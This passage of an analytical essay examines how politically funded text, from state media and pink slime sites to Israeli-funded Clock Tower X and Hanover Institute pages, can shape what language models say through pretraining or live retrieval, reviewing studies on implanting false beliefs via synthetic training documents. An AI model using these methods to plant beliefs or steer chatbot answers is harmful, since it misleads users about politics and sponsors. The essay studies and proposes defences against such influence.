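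The researchers acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive by itself. They don't know how the labs train their models, and no experiment can show what a commercial model would say if it had not been trained on text produced under state media control. Their case depends on the studies supporting one another. I think it is reasonable to accept that the influence is real, though its size is still unknown.

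They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other training data and is spoken mostly in one country. Metric Media meets the first two conditions to some extent, but it writes in English, where its articles compete with far more independent text. Its best chance of influencing a model is probably on local subjects that few others cover.

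### Training on American partisan news

The best-known experiment with American news is fairly old. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three contained news articles and three contained Reddit posts, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection of each. They then scored the models with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

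The models generally moved in the direction of the text, but not far. News articles changed RoBERTa's position by an average of 0.64 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic scale, while Reddit posts changed it by 1.60 and 0.61, respectively. The one large shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model to either extreme.

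Feng and colleagues also taught the different versions of RoBERTa to detect false political claims. Versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Overall accuracy fell from 88.8 percent to 86.5 percent after training on right-leaning news, but hardly changed after training on left-leaning news. A partisan source can therefore change how a model judges other sources even if the model's answers to a questionnaire barely change.

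These results are a poor guide to how pink slime affects models, because Feng and colleagues chose established news outlets, filtered out hateful content, and tested two models that are very small by current standards. One of them, RoBERTa, only fills in missing words, so the researchers inferred its stance from whether it rated words like "agree" or "disagree" as more likely.

Newer research on American partisanship has looked more at what existing models have already learned. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the beginnings of 84 sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one from before Meta trained it to act as an assistant and one from after. The earlier version, the base model, often continued in a partisan voice. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. Given "The ACLU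 fights for", it went on to write "We work to ensure", as if it were the civil liberties group, and it did much the same for the Heritage Foundation.

The most likely reason is that the model was trained on the groups' own web pages, or on text that quoted them at length. This suggests that advocacy text has a recognisable effect on a base model's output. But Tam didn't vary the training data, so it isn't possible to tell from the completions how much of the effect came from advocacy groups' text and how much from ordinary news about them.

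No published experiment appears to have repeated Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media with American pink slime. The articles needed for one exist, since Horne and Gruppi compared the pink slime articles in NELA-PS with a separate set from authentic local papers. A researcher could match articles from the two sets by place, date and subject, train a copy of the same model on each set, and ask both copies about the local officials the articles cover.

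### What later training does to the slant

Labs normally train a base model further before users talk to it, first on examples of good answers and then usually on comparisons between better and worse ones. This later training can hide a slant learned in pretraining, strengthen it or add a new one.

In Tam's tests, Meta's later training hid the slant. The model then answered every political prompt with a neutral description or a list of arguments from several sides. Tam also measured a partisan signal in the model's internal activity, using a pattern that distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. The signal varied less than a third as much after the later training as before, but it was still there, and earlier experiments had shown that amplifying it made the model write partisan text again. The before-and-after comparison is somewhat uncertain because Tam derived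 the pattern from the finished assistant, and it may not mean quite the same thing in the base model.

Tam also argues that questionnaires may create part of the left-wing slant that other researchers report. If a model has to agree or disagree that the government should regulate companies more, it can't give the balanced answer it otherwise would. The political compass scores in Feng and colleagues and the policy scores in Ceron and colleagues both depend on agree-or-disagree statements. A slant on forced choices is still worth knowing about, but it may not appear in answers to open questions.

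Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's positions leaned in the same direction at every training stage, but most became more pronounced after the later training. Its instruction examples contained less political material than the pretraining corpora, but that material leaned further left. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites similar research by Faulborn and colleagues, who found that base models are often relatively neutral while instruction-trained ones lean more to the left. The pattern may not be specific to politics. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 had some bias after pretraining and that instruction training roughly doubled it.

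*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) most directly challenges the idea that pretraining text is responsible for models' political slant. It compares base models and finished chat models from seven families. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. After later training, the models of all three Western developers became less favourable to China, and those of three of the four Chinese developers became more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen is the clearest example. Although its base model was trained mainly on Chinese text, it scored −0.15 on a log-odds scale where zero is neutral. The finished chat model scored 2.91. Read as simple probabilities, these scores mean that Qwen went from taking China's side 46 percent of the time to about 95 percent.

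If Chinese pretraining text had a strong effect by itself, Qwen's base model should have favoured China. One possible reply is that base models answer questions poorly and inconsistently, so a slant may not show until later training teaches them to answer. That would fit the experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which every version of Llama got identical instruction training, so only the added text could have caused the differences. The two results are compatible, because pretraining text can shift a model's answers and the developer's later choices can shift them again, possibly in the other direction.

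The later training in the Llama experiment was also much lighter than a commercial lab's. When Waight and colleagues translated the same instruction examples into Chinese, all three sets of added documents had a smaller effect on answers to Chinese questions. A lab that does extensive later training in many languages may therefore remove some of the influence of politically funded text, even unintentionally.

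These experiments compare different texts or different stages of training. Waight and colleagues compared scripted articles with unscripted ones, but they didn't train another copy of Llama on the same scripted articles with a line at the top stating that the government wrote them. Feng and colleagues didn't compare partisan articles with and without a note about who owned the outlet. These results are evidence that political text can change a model's answers, but they can't show whether a sponsorship notice would have reduced the change.

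## Whether losing the label matters, apart from the text itself

Anyone who argues that a lost sponsorship notice changes what a model says about politics has to accept four premises:

1. The web page carried a notice or another sign of its source.
2. The crawl pipeline removed it.
3. A model that saw the notice in training would have learned something different from the page.
4. That difference would reach the model's answers about politics.

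Elm County Future's article had a "Paid for by" line, but the Elm County Courier-Post, the invented pink slime site, never had one, so the argument about losing a label doesn't apply to it. Extractors very likely remove most footer notices, although nobody has counted how many. The main dispute is about what the model learns and how it then answers. Removing the notice makes no practical difference if the model would have learned the same thing with the notice in place, or if the difference never reaches a user.

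### What a label might do

Suppose Elm County Future's article says that its candidate cut the county's debt by 30 percent. A label could change how a model handles that claim in several ways:

- The model could discount the claim and become less likely to repeat the figure as a fact.
- It could attribute the claim, answering that the candidate cut the debt "according to Elm County Future".
- It could disclose the sponsor, telling a user who asks about the article that a political committee paid for it.

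A model that can name the committee may still give the 30 percent figure as fact when someone asks about the county's debt. Another model could discount the figure without being able to name the committee. A model that ignored all paid claims would know less about Elm County, because such claims are often true. Disclosure depends least on where the notice appears, since a model can still learn which footer tends to follow an article.

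### Random tags that marked good and bad sources

The best evidence that training can teach a model to discount a labelled source comes from an experiment with invented sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) started with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that was already pretrained. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string of letters as an alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".

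The training text contained two kinds of item, always in separate documents. A definition linked an alias to a person and normally began with a tag, another random string that stood for the source. A question item paired a question about the alias with its answer, for example that xyz was a queen.

In the first stage, the model trained on both kinds of item. Definitions with one tag were always right, so if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong, so one might say that abc was Socrates while the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom. Because the tags were meaningless strings, the model could learn which tag marked reliable definitions only by combining definitions with answers from other documents.

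In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions covering new aliases and new people. Both tags appeared again, but this time every definition was correct. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text.

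They describe the differences as "small but significant" and repeated the main experiment 20 times with new random strings. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It may therefore be stronger in today's commercial models, but the experiment didn't include any models that large.

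In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, and they write that they are unsure why. When they trained a model on all the data at once instead of in two stages, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

This makes it doubtful that the model had simply learned to favour the reliable source. But the closest parallel to losing a sponsorship notice is the comparison between the unreliable tag and the unfamiliar one, because the unfamiliar tag, like a page without its notice, gives the model no warning. On the name question, the model learned less from definitions with the unreliable tag than from those with the unfamiliar one, as we would expect if losing a notice matters. The parallel is imperfect because every definition had a tag,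 so the experiment never tested removing one.

When the tag came at the end, after the alias and the name, its effect disappeared on the name question and was weaker on the others. Most sponsorship notices also come at the end, in the footer.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted errors. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. Real sponsorship notices may be closer to this case, because "Paid for by" appears on pages with true claims as well as false ones. Unless other documents contradict paid pages more often than unpaid ones, training is unlikely to teach a model to discount paid pages. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, they influenced the model more than a definition's actual agreement with the answers. A model could therefore learn to reject true statements from a source with a bad record.

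The experiment provides less evidence that models can attribute what they learn to its source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity, which tag an alias's definition had carried. The classifier did no better than guessing when the tag was in its normal place at the front. The model had apparently learned less from the unreliable source without retaining usable information about which source each definition came from. The classifier did succeed when the tag was between the alias and the name.

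There are two main explanations for the effect. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats it as an inference. If a source's statements keep fitting the rest of the training data, the best explanation is that the source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a more mechanical process. After the first stage, an adjustment that helped the model predict a definition with the reliable tag tended to help it predict the matching answers too. They measured this and found the expected difference between the tags, but they don't know what causes it. They used only toy data and say the effect still needs to be reproduced with text that real models train on.

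### Changing the credentials of training documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used documents that look much more like web pages and found that a source's apparent standing had almost no effect. They were testing how firmly training can implant a false fact in a model. For each fact, they trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported it and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some facts were plausible, such as a golfer's decision about which tour to join, and some were absurd, such as a new law of gravity.

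For the credibility test, Claude rewrote the documents in four ways. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited invented but believable ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model accepted the false facts about equally often after training on any of these three. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered acceptance on some tests. But that rewrite changed much more of the text, so it isn't clear that the loss of authority was the cause.

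This isn't quite a test of sponsorship notices, because an affiliation identifies the speaker and not the sponsor. Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues is closer. Every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The warnings reduced acceptance of the absurd claims but made little or no difference to the plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

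This is strong evidence that a footer would have little effect. "Paid for by Elm County Future" doesn't say that anything in the article is false, and it usually comes last. Text in front of a training document can sometimes make a difference, though. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the fact was true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model no longer accepted the fact.

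Two differences may explain why the tags had an effect and the credentials didn't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of answers from which it could learn that each tag was always right or always wrong. Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever the model had already learned about famous institutions and warnings. They also used a huge number of documents that all supported the same fact. By 10,000 documents, acceptance of the more plausible facts was already high on direct questions, so credentials could add little at 40,000. A label might matter more with only a few articles about a school board, but neither experiment tested that.

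### Sources that a model reads in a prompt

Many more experiments test how models use source names in a prompt, the text a model reads just before it answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and each named an invented source. The researchers measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

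Repetition reversed this preference. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, every model favoured the social media user. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, even though repeating the table added no new source. Naming two users above a single table had a much smaller effect, about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

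That is a bad sign for labels on network sites, whose reworded copies of a story tend to survive near-duplicate removal.

Schuster and colleagues also found that all 13 models preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available". A sponsorship notice could therefore make a model more likely to accept a claim, especially if the sponsoring committee has an official-sounding name, although people who want to preserve notices usually assume they make a model less likely to accept it.

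The names of real news outlets have much less influence. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular outlet had given a different number, and measured how much they changed their answers. Across 132 outlets, the size of the change had almost no correlation with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at using reliability.

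The models had some information about the outlets but didn't make full use of it. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each outlet first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with an index that combines several published ratings. The results are consistent with those of Schuster and colleagues, because a government agency and an anonymous user differ far more than two news outlets do. The difference between a pink slime site and a real local paper is closer to the difference between two news outlets.

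In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) told models to ignore untrustworthy sources. Their synthetic documents imitated seven kinds of source, from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy writing, and each was labeled with its source. In one task, only an unreliable document answered the question, so the models should have declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 gave the document's answer at least 99 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so between 37 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the source.

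The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When Britannica contradicted an unsigned text, GPT-4o was wrong 11 percent of the time and o3 about 2 percent. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But in local politics, there may be no other document to contradict a pink slime site, because it may be the only outlet that covers a school board.

Telling a model directly that a source is useless may not stop the model from following it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two open models still moved towards a source's answer when the prompt described the source as right 0 percent of the time, although the sensible response was to move away from that answer.

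### Why prompts don't settle what happens in training

When a model answers from an article in its prompt, both the claim and its label are available. If the article was only in the training data, the label is absent when a user later asks a question, so it can affect the answer only if it changed how training adjusted the model's weights.

Losing the label could matter in principle. Training on an unlabeled article raises the probability of its words in general, while putting a label in front raises their probability after that label. With the label, the model might learn that Elm County Future writes this way, and its output might change less when the label is absent. This is part of the case for metadata conditioning, which puts a source label before each document during pretraining. But the model might also learn the article's claims regardless of the label, and a prompt experiment can't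 show which of these happens.

The model tested by Slocum and colleagues recognised the warnings when it read the documents in a prompt, but it still learned the plausible false facts from them in training. A model's result on the SMeL Test therefore wouldn't show whether it had discounted unreliable pages during pretraining. Even a model that repeats whatever is in its prompt could still have learned less from a labelled source.

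Models also abandon a claim more readily when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training documents. Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact in a prompt influenced a model's work on related tasks, but that the model often abandoned it when challenged. After training on documents, the model usually kept the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that in 0.6 percent of conversations, an ordinary model kept a false fact from its prompt after two rebuttals. Versions with extra training kept it in 47 to 55 percent when the fact was inside a special tag. How a model treats marked text in a prompt therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

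### Working out the source without a notice

One objection to the whole argument is that a model may not need a notice, because it can infer the source from an article's style and topic. If the text alone makes the source almost certain, a label adds almost no information. There is some evidence for this. In Tam's tests, a base model given the start of a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union continued in the group's own voice. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models normally pretrain on documents without metadata, so they must distinguish sources mainly by "superficial stylistic cues".

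Style is least useful for telling sources apart when one imitates another, as pink slime sites do. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated their test with real news articles, pairing Reuters stories with stories on the same subjects from unreliable sites. They inserted a small contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from an average of 9 percent on the synthetic documents to 24 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 20 to 29 percent. The researchers suggest that the similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. The prompts still labelled the Reuters stories, so the labels evidently didn't make up for the similarity in style.

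Style also can't reveal who paid for an article. Two committees that support the same candidate could publish identical praise, and a donor's name may never appear in the articles the donor funds. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that a model needs notices to discount partisan text than against the claim that it needs notices to disclose a sponsor.

A model may learn a source's claims even if it can infer the source. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how realistic their training documents looked. For most of the facts, it rated the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. Recognising a source, whether by its style or from a notice, may therefore not lead a model to discount it. This weakens both the objection and the case for notices.

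### From what a model learns to what it says about politics

A label that only weakens an article's influence can't have a larger effect than the article itself. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, a perfect label could have removed at most the roughly 30 points that the state-scripted articles added. If a few thousand pink slime articles in ordinary pretraining changed a model's answers by 2 points, restoring every label could remove at most those 2 points. This limit wouldn't apply if labels made models accept claims more readily or pushed them towards the opposite view.

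What a model learns from documents can affect its answers on related subjects. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested it with tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Models trained on this and other false facts usually applied them in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones. If a label had reduced what the model learned, these answers would probably have changed too.

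The effect of a lost notice is harder to judge in political answers, because a developer's later training can hide what the model learned. The loss seems most likely to matter for factual questions about local candidates and officials, since the developer is unlikely to have trained the model on those questions specifically.

### An experiment that would separate the label from the text

No published experiment appears to have trained models on the same political articles with and without their sponsorship notices. A researcher could do this by continuing the pretraining of four copies of one model, each on a different version of the same collection:

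| Version | What each document contains | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | The article alone | How the text affects the model without any label |
| Notice in place | The article, with the notice where the publisher put it | Whether deleting real notices changes anything |
| Label in front | The source and sponsor, followed by the article | Whether a better position makes a difference |
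| Shuffled labels | The same labels in front of randomly chosen articles | Whether the label has to be correct |

Comparing the no-notice and notice-in-place versions is the most direct way to answer the question about crawl pipelines. If those two models gave the same answers but the label-in-front model gave different ones, preserving footers would be pointless unless someone also moved the notices to the top. If shuffled labels worked as well as correct ones, the effect would come from having a label, not from the information in it.

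Shuffling the labels only works if the collection contains several sources. If every article came from Elm County Future, a shuffled label would still be correct. The collection should include partisan articles from both sides and articles from ordinary local papers. It should also include independent reports that confirm some of the partisan claims and contradict others, so that the model has a chance to learn which labels go with errors, as Pythia did with the random tags. Without those reports, a null result would be hard to interpret.

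Political committees and registered foreign agents would be good sources of articles with real notices. Most pink slime pages have no notice, so the researcher would have to write one, and the experiment would then test a disclosure that the sites could make but don't.

All four copies should start from the same model, see the articles in the same order and receive the same later training. The test questions shouldn't contain the labels, or the researcher would be testing the prompt again. To cover the different things a label might do, the questions should ask about the articles' claims, who made them and who paid. Running the experiment with a few hundred articles as well as many thousands would show whether repetition outweighs the label's effect.

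### How many questions it would need

Waight and colleagues used 144 questions, which was enough to detect the large effect of the scripted articles. It would be too few for a comparison between labels. If two models give the favourable answer in shares p₁ and p₂ of their n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With both shares near 50 percent and 144 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/144 + 0.25/144), or about 0.059. By the usual 95 percent standard, a difference has to be at least 1.96 times the standard error to rule out chance. The experiment would therefore miss differences smaller than 0.115, or roughly 12 percentage points.

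If the true difference were exactly that size, the measured difference would still fall short about half the time, because it varies around the true one. A true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error to be detected in 80 percent of attempts.

| Questions per model | Smallest difference that would pass the test | True difference it would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
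| 144 | 11.5 points | 16.5 points |
| 600 | 5.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 1,570 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

Suppose the articles raise the favourable share from 50 to 80 percent without a label, but only to 70 percent with one. The label would then remove a third of the effect. That would be an important result, but an experiment with 144 questions per model would fail to detect this reduction about half the time.

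Asking every model the same questions and comparing the answers one by one would help a researcher detect smaller differences. If two models gave the same kind of answer to 80 percent of the questions, the researcher could detect differences of about 7 points with 144 questions. But asking more questions can't correct for differences between training runs. Two copies trained on identical text can give somewhat different answers if the order of the documents changes, so the researcher would also need to train each version several times.

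## Chatbots that read paid sites live

A model usually trains on an article's text without its web address or sponsorship notice. When a chatbot retrieves pages live, its software typically sends a query to a search engine and puts text from some of the results in the prompt. The company running the chatbot therefore knows which site supplied the text, and any sponsorship notice may still be on the page.

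If the answer doesn't mention the sponsor, the cause could be in the software or the model. The software may pass on only the passages that best match the question, or clean the page with an extractor that drops the footer. Or the model may receive the sponsorship notice but not use it, much as the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment made little use of the information they had about news outlets. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which of these happened.

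### Clock Tower X and "GPT framing"

Clock Tower X's work for Israel is the best-documented attempt to supply chatbots with paid pages. Clock Tower X is an American firm founded by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. It is a subcontractor of Havas, a French advertising group that works for Israel's Foreign Ministry through LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency.

In autumn 2025, Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that the contract was worth $6 million. Most of the terms it described concerned human audiences. At least 80 percent of the content had to suit Gen Z, and the campaign had to reach at least 50 million impressions a month. One clause about chatbots committed the firm to "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations."

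"GPT framing" presumably means getting a chatbot to present a subject as Israel would. The clause doesn't specify whether to do this through training or retrieval, but the rest of the plan fits retrieval better. The contract included software from Market Brew, a company that helps clients rank higher in search engines. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (April 25, 2026), the team built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that the idea that anyone could persuade AI systems directly was a misconception, and that the aim was to make systems "more likely to retrieve" the client's information.

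The payments grew quickly. Israel at first paid $1.5 million a month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that Justice Department filings record $15 million in payments from Havas between October 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement for seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, covering April to October. These payments, $31.5 million in all, bring the total to $46.5 million, the figure in most later news stories.

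The $46.5 million cannot all be attributed to influencing chatbots. The June agreement labels every payment "Digital Advertising", and Axios reported that Parscale's team was also running advertisements and a text messaging campaign.

### Eleven sites with a notice on each

The Washington Examiner identified at least 11 websites, each with its own name and subject. Allyvia describes the benefits of the American alliance with Israel, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Axios counted nine websites, and The Guardian counted seven.

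All 11 sites carry a statement that Clock Tower X runs them on Israel's behalf. American law requires foreign agents to label their material this way, and the firm uses a standard notice. Its campaign email *This is how we keep America safe* (2026) describes the material as "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel."

Parscale told the Washington Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," pointing out that the firm had disclosed the sites in its filings. Parscale also denied running a foreign influence campaign and called it ethical to ensure that AI systems represent accurate information. The point about filings is a good defence on disclosure. A list of filings from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) shows that Clock Tower X submitted copies of its materials 16 times in July 2026 alone.

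A sponsorship notice on a web page informs only the people who open the page. Most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site's late July 2026 investigation, *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*. Someone who gets the same argument from a chatbot learns who paid for it only if the chatbot tells them or they follow the link.

### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026, a second Havas subcontractor, the New York media company Piro, began distributing reports from a site called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The Guardian could find no legal entity by that name, and the site lists no address or staff. Between August 6 and 14, the site published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words, with 73 of the reports published on August 12 and 13.

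Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 of the reports through an AI text detector, which classed 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but it's hard to see how people could have written 73 reports in two days, at an average of almost 5,000 words each.

All but one of the headlines open with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports cite real sources, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, and the slant comes mostly from what they emphasise. The Guardian counted 20 reports that answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by pointing out that no court has reached a verdict. A 2022 study of antisemitic comments on European news outlets' Facebook pages appears 454 times across 88 reports, including one on land registration.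 Checking a report's figures one by one wouldn't reveal this kind of slant.

The site's provenance signals conflict. A notice at the bottom identifies Piro, Havas and the Israeli government's advertising agency, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026), but the site originally stated that the institute had no external funding. According to the current funding page, that statement "was true when it was written." 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a $900,000 invoice that is hard to reconcile with this claim, because Havas gave it to Piro on April 30, more than three months before the first reports went up. A chatbot's account of the institute's funding could therefore have depended on which part of the site its software had fetched.

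The dates are also doubtful. The copy of the Hanover Institute's *Anti-Zionism Antisemitism* (2026) in the Justice Department's files is dated June 25, with an update on August 6, the day The Guardian's count begins. June 25 may be when the report was drafted.

Unlike Clock Tower X's contract, Piro's filings don't mention language models. But Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and the site had an llms.txt file, which describes a website's contents for AI systems. The file's first version was the standard one from Res, a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the older practice of search engine optimisation (Porath, *Israel’s flailing chatbot army*, 2026). Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, has said that Israel hired the firm to counter misinformation with "verifiable information".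 Israel's foreign ministry denies conducting influence operations in the United States.

### What happened when journalists asked

Several news organisations have tested whether chatbots cite these sites. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* summarises tests by Politico, which first reported on the Hanover site. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes its own test and one by the Jerusalem Post. Axios ran a single search, and the sample sizes of the other tests are unknown.

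| Published in 2026 | Tester | Chatbots | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Unspecified prompts | No citation of Clock Tower X's sites |
| April 25 | Axios | ChatGPT | A search about Israel and Hamas, using wording from one of the sites | No citation |
| Late July | Drop Site | Perplexity | "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
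| Late July | Drop Site | Perplexity, Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | The latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini disclosed the Israeli connection; Perplexity and Copilot didn't |
| August 14 | Politico, according to Politis | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Both cited Hanover |
| By August 21 | Jerusalem Post, according to Novara Media | Perplexity | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Relied heavily on Hanover |
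| August 21 | Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Questions similar to those in the earlier tests | No citation |
| August 26 | The Guardian | ChatGPT | New research from the Hanover Institute | Links to four reports and a warning about its funding |

Drop Site also found Copilot citing Clock Tower X's sites. The early tests covered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whereas Drop Site reported citations from Perplexity and Copilot. Perplexity might have cited Allyvia in April too if someone had tested it, so these findings don't establish that chatbots began citing the sites between April and July.

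The Hanover results are harder to reconcile, because Perplexity cited the site in its answers to Politico and the Jerusalem Post but not in its answers to Novara Media. The questions may have differed, the search results may have changed, or the difference may have been chance. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on third-party infrastructure to search the web, so its results can vary between searches.

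A failed search is weak evidence that a chatbot never cites a site. If the chatbot cites the site in a share p of its answers to relevant questions, the probability of no citation in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10 percent, a single search like Axios's would turn up no citation 90 percent of the time, and a set of 20 questions would turn up none about 12 percent of the time. A tester would need 29 questions without a citation to rule out a 10 percent rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. One citation shows that a chatbot can retrieve the site, but not how often it does.

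### Why some chatbots named the sponsor

The Paxpoint question made disclosure easier than usual because it named the site. A user who asks about military cooperation may never have heard of Allyvia. The three chatbots that flagged Paxpoint might not have identified Israel as the sponsor if one of the sites had only appeared as a source for a policy question.

The chatbots might also have learned about the sponsor from a source other than the notice. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT about the Hanover Institute, it gave a warning that linked to reporting from the Quincy Institute. Such a warning depends on journalists having already exposed the site. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported on another Israeli-funded website on September 22. Until someone writes about such a site, its notice may be the only sign of who pays for it.

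When Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher, raised Hanover's disclosure notice with Perplexity, the chatbot replied that users could visit the website and judge its trustworthiness for themselves. This suggests that losing the footer may not have been the only problem, although a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence.

To separate the two causes, a researcher could turn off web search, paste a page from Allyvia into the prompt, and ask the military cooperation question, once with the page's footer and once without it. If the model mentions Israel's sponsorship only when the footer is included, the retrieval software should preserve footers. If it doesn't mention the sponsorship either way, preserving the footer won't help by itself. The company could instead have its software look up each web address in a list of known foreign agents' sites and add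 the sponsor's name to the answer.

### The dispute over Pravda citations

Researchers disagree more openly about whether the Russian Pravda network has manipulated chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on 15 false stories the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found little evidence of successful manipulation.

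| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | About 15 false stories from the network | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked narratives, asked from Manchester and Bern |
| Repeated false claims | About a third of the time | 5% of answers |
| Cited the sites | 7 of the 10 chatbots cited Pravda articles | 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites |

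NewsGuard's figures come from the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* and a passage quoted in *A new type of disinformation campaign based on LLM grooming*. The Harvard study's percentages come from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The two figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because one counts chatbots and the other counts answers. The Alliance also attributes 207 false claims to the chatbots, but NewsGuard tested only 15 stories, so the 207 presumably refers to claims on the network's own sites.

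Alyukov and colleagues attribute many of the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable coverage. If no reputable outlet has written about an invented story, a search will mostly find the sites that spread it. NewsGuard asked only about stories from the Pravda network, which made such gaps likely. Its figure of one third therefore helps judge how chatbots handle those stories, but it's a poor estimate of how often they repeat Russian propaganda in answer to ordinary questions about Ukraine.

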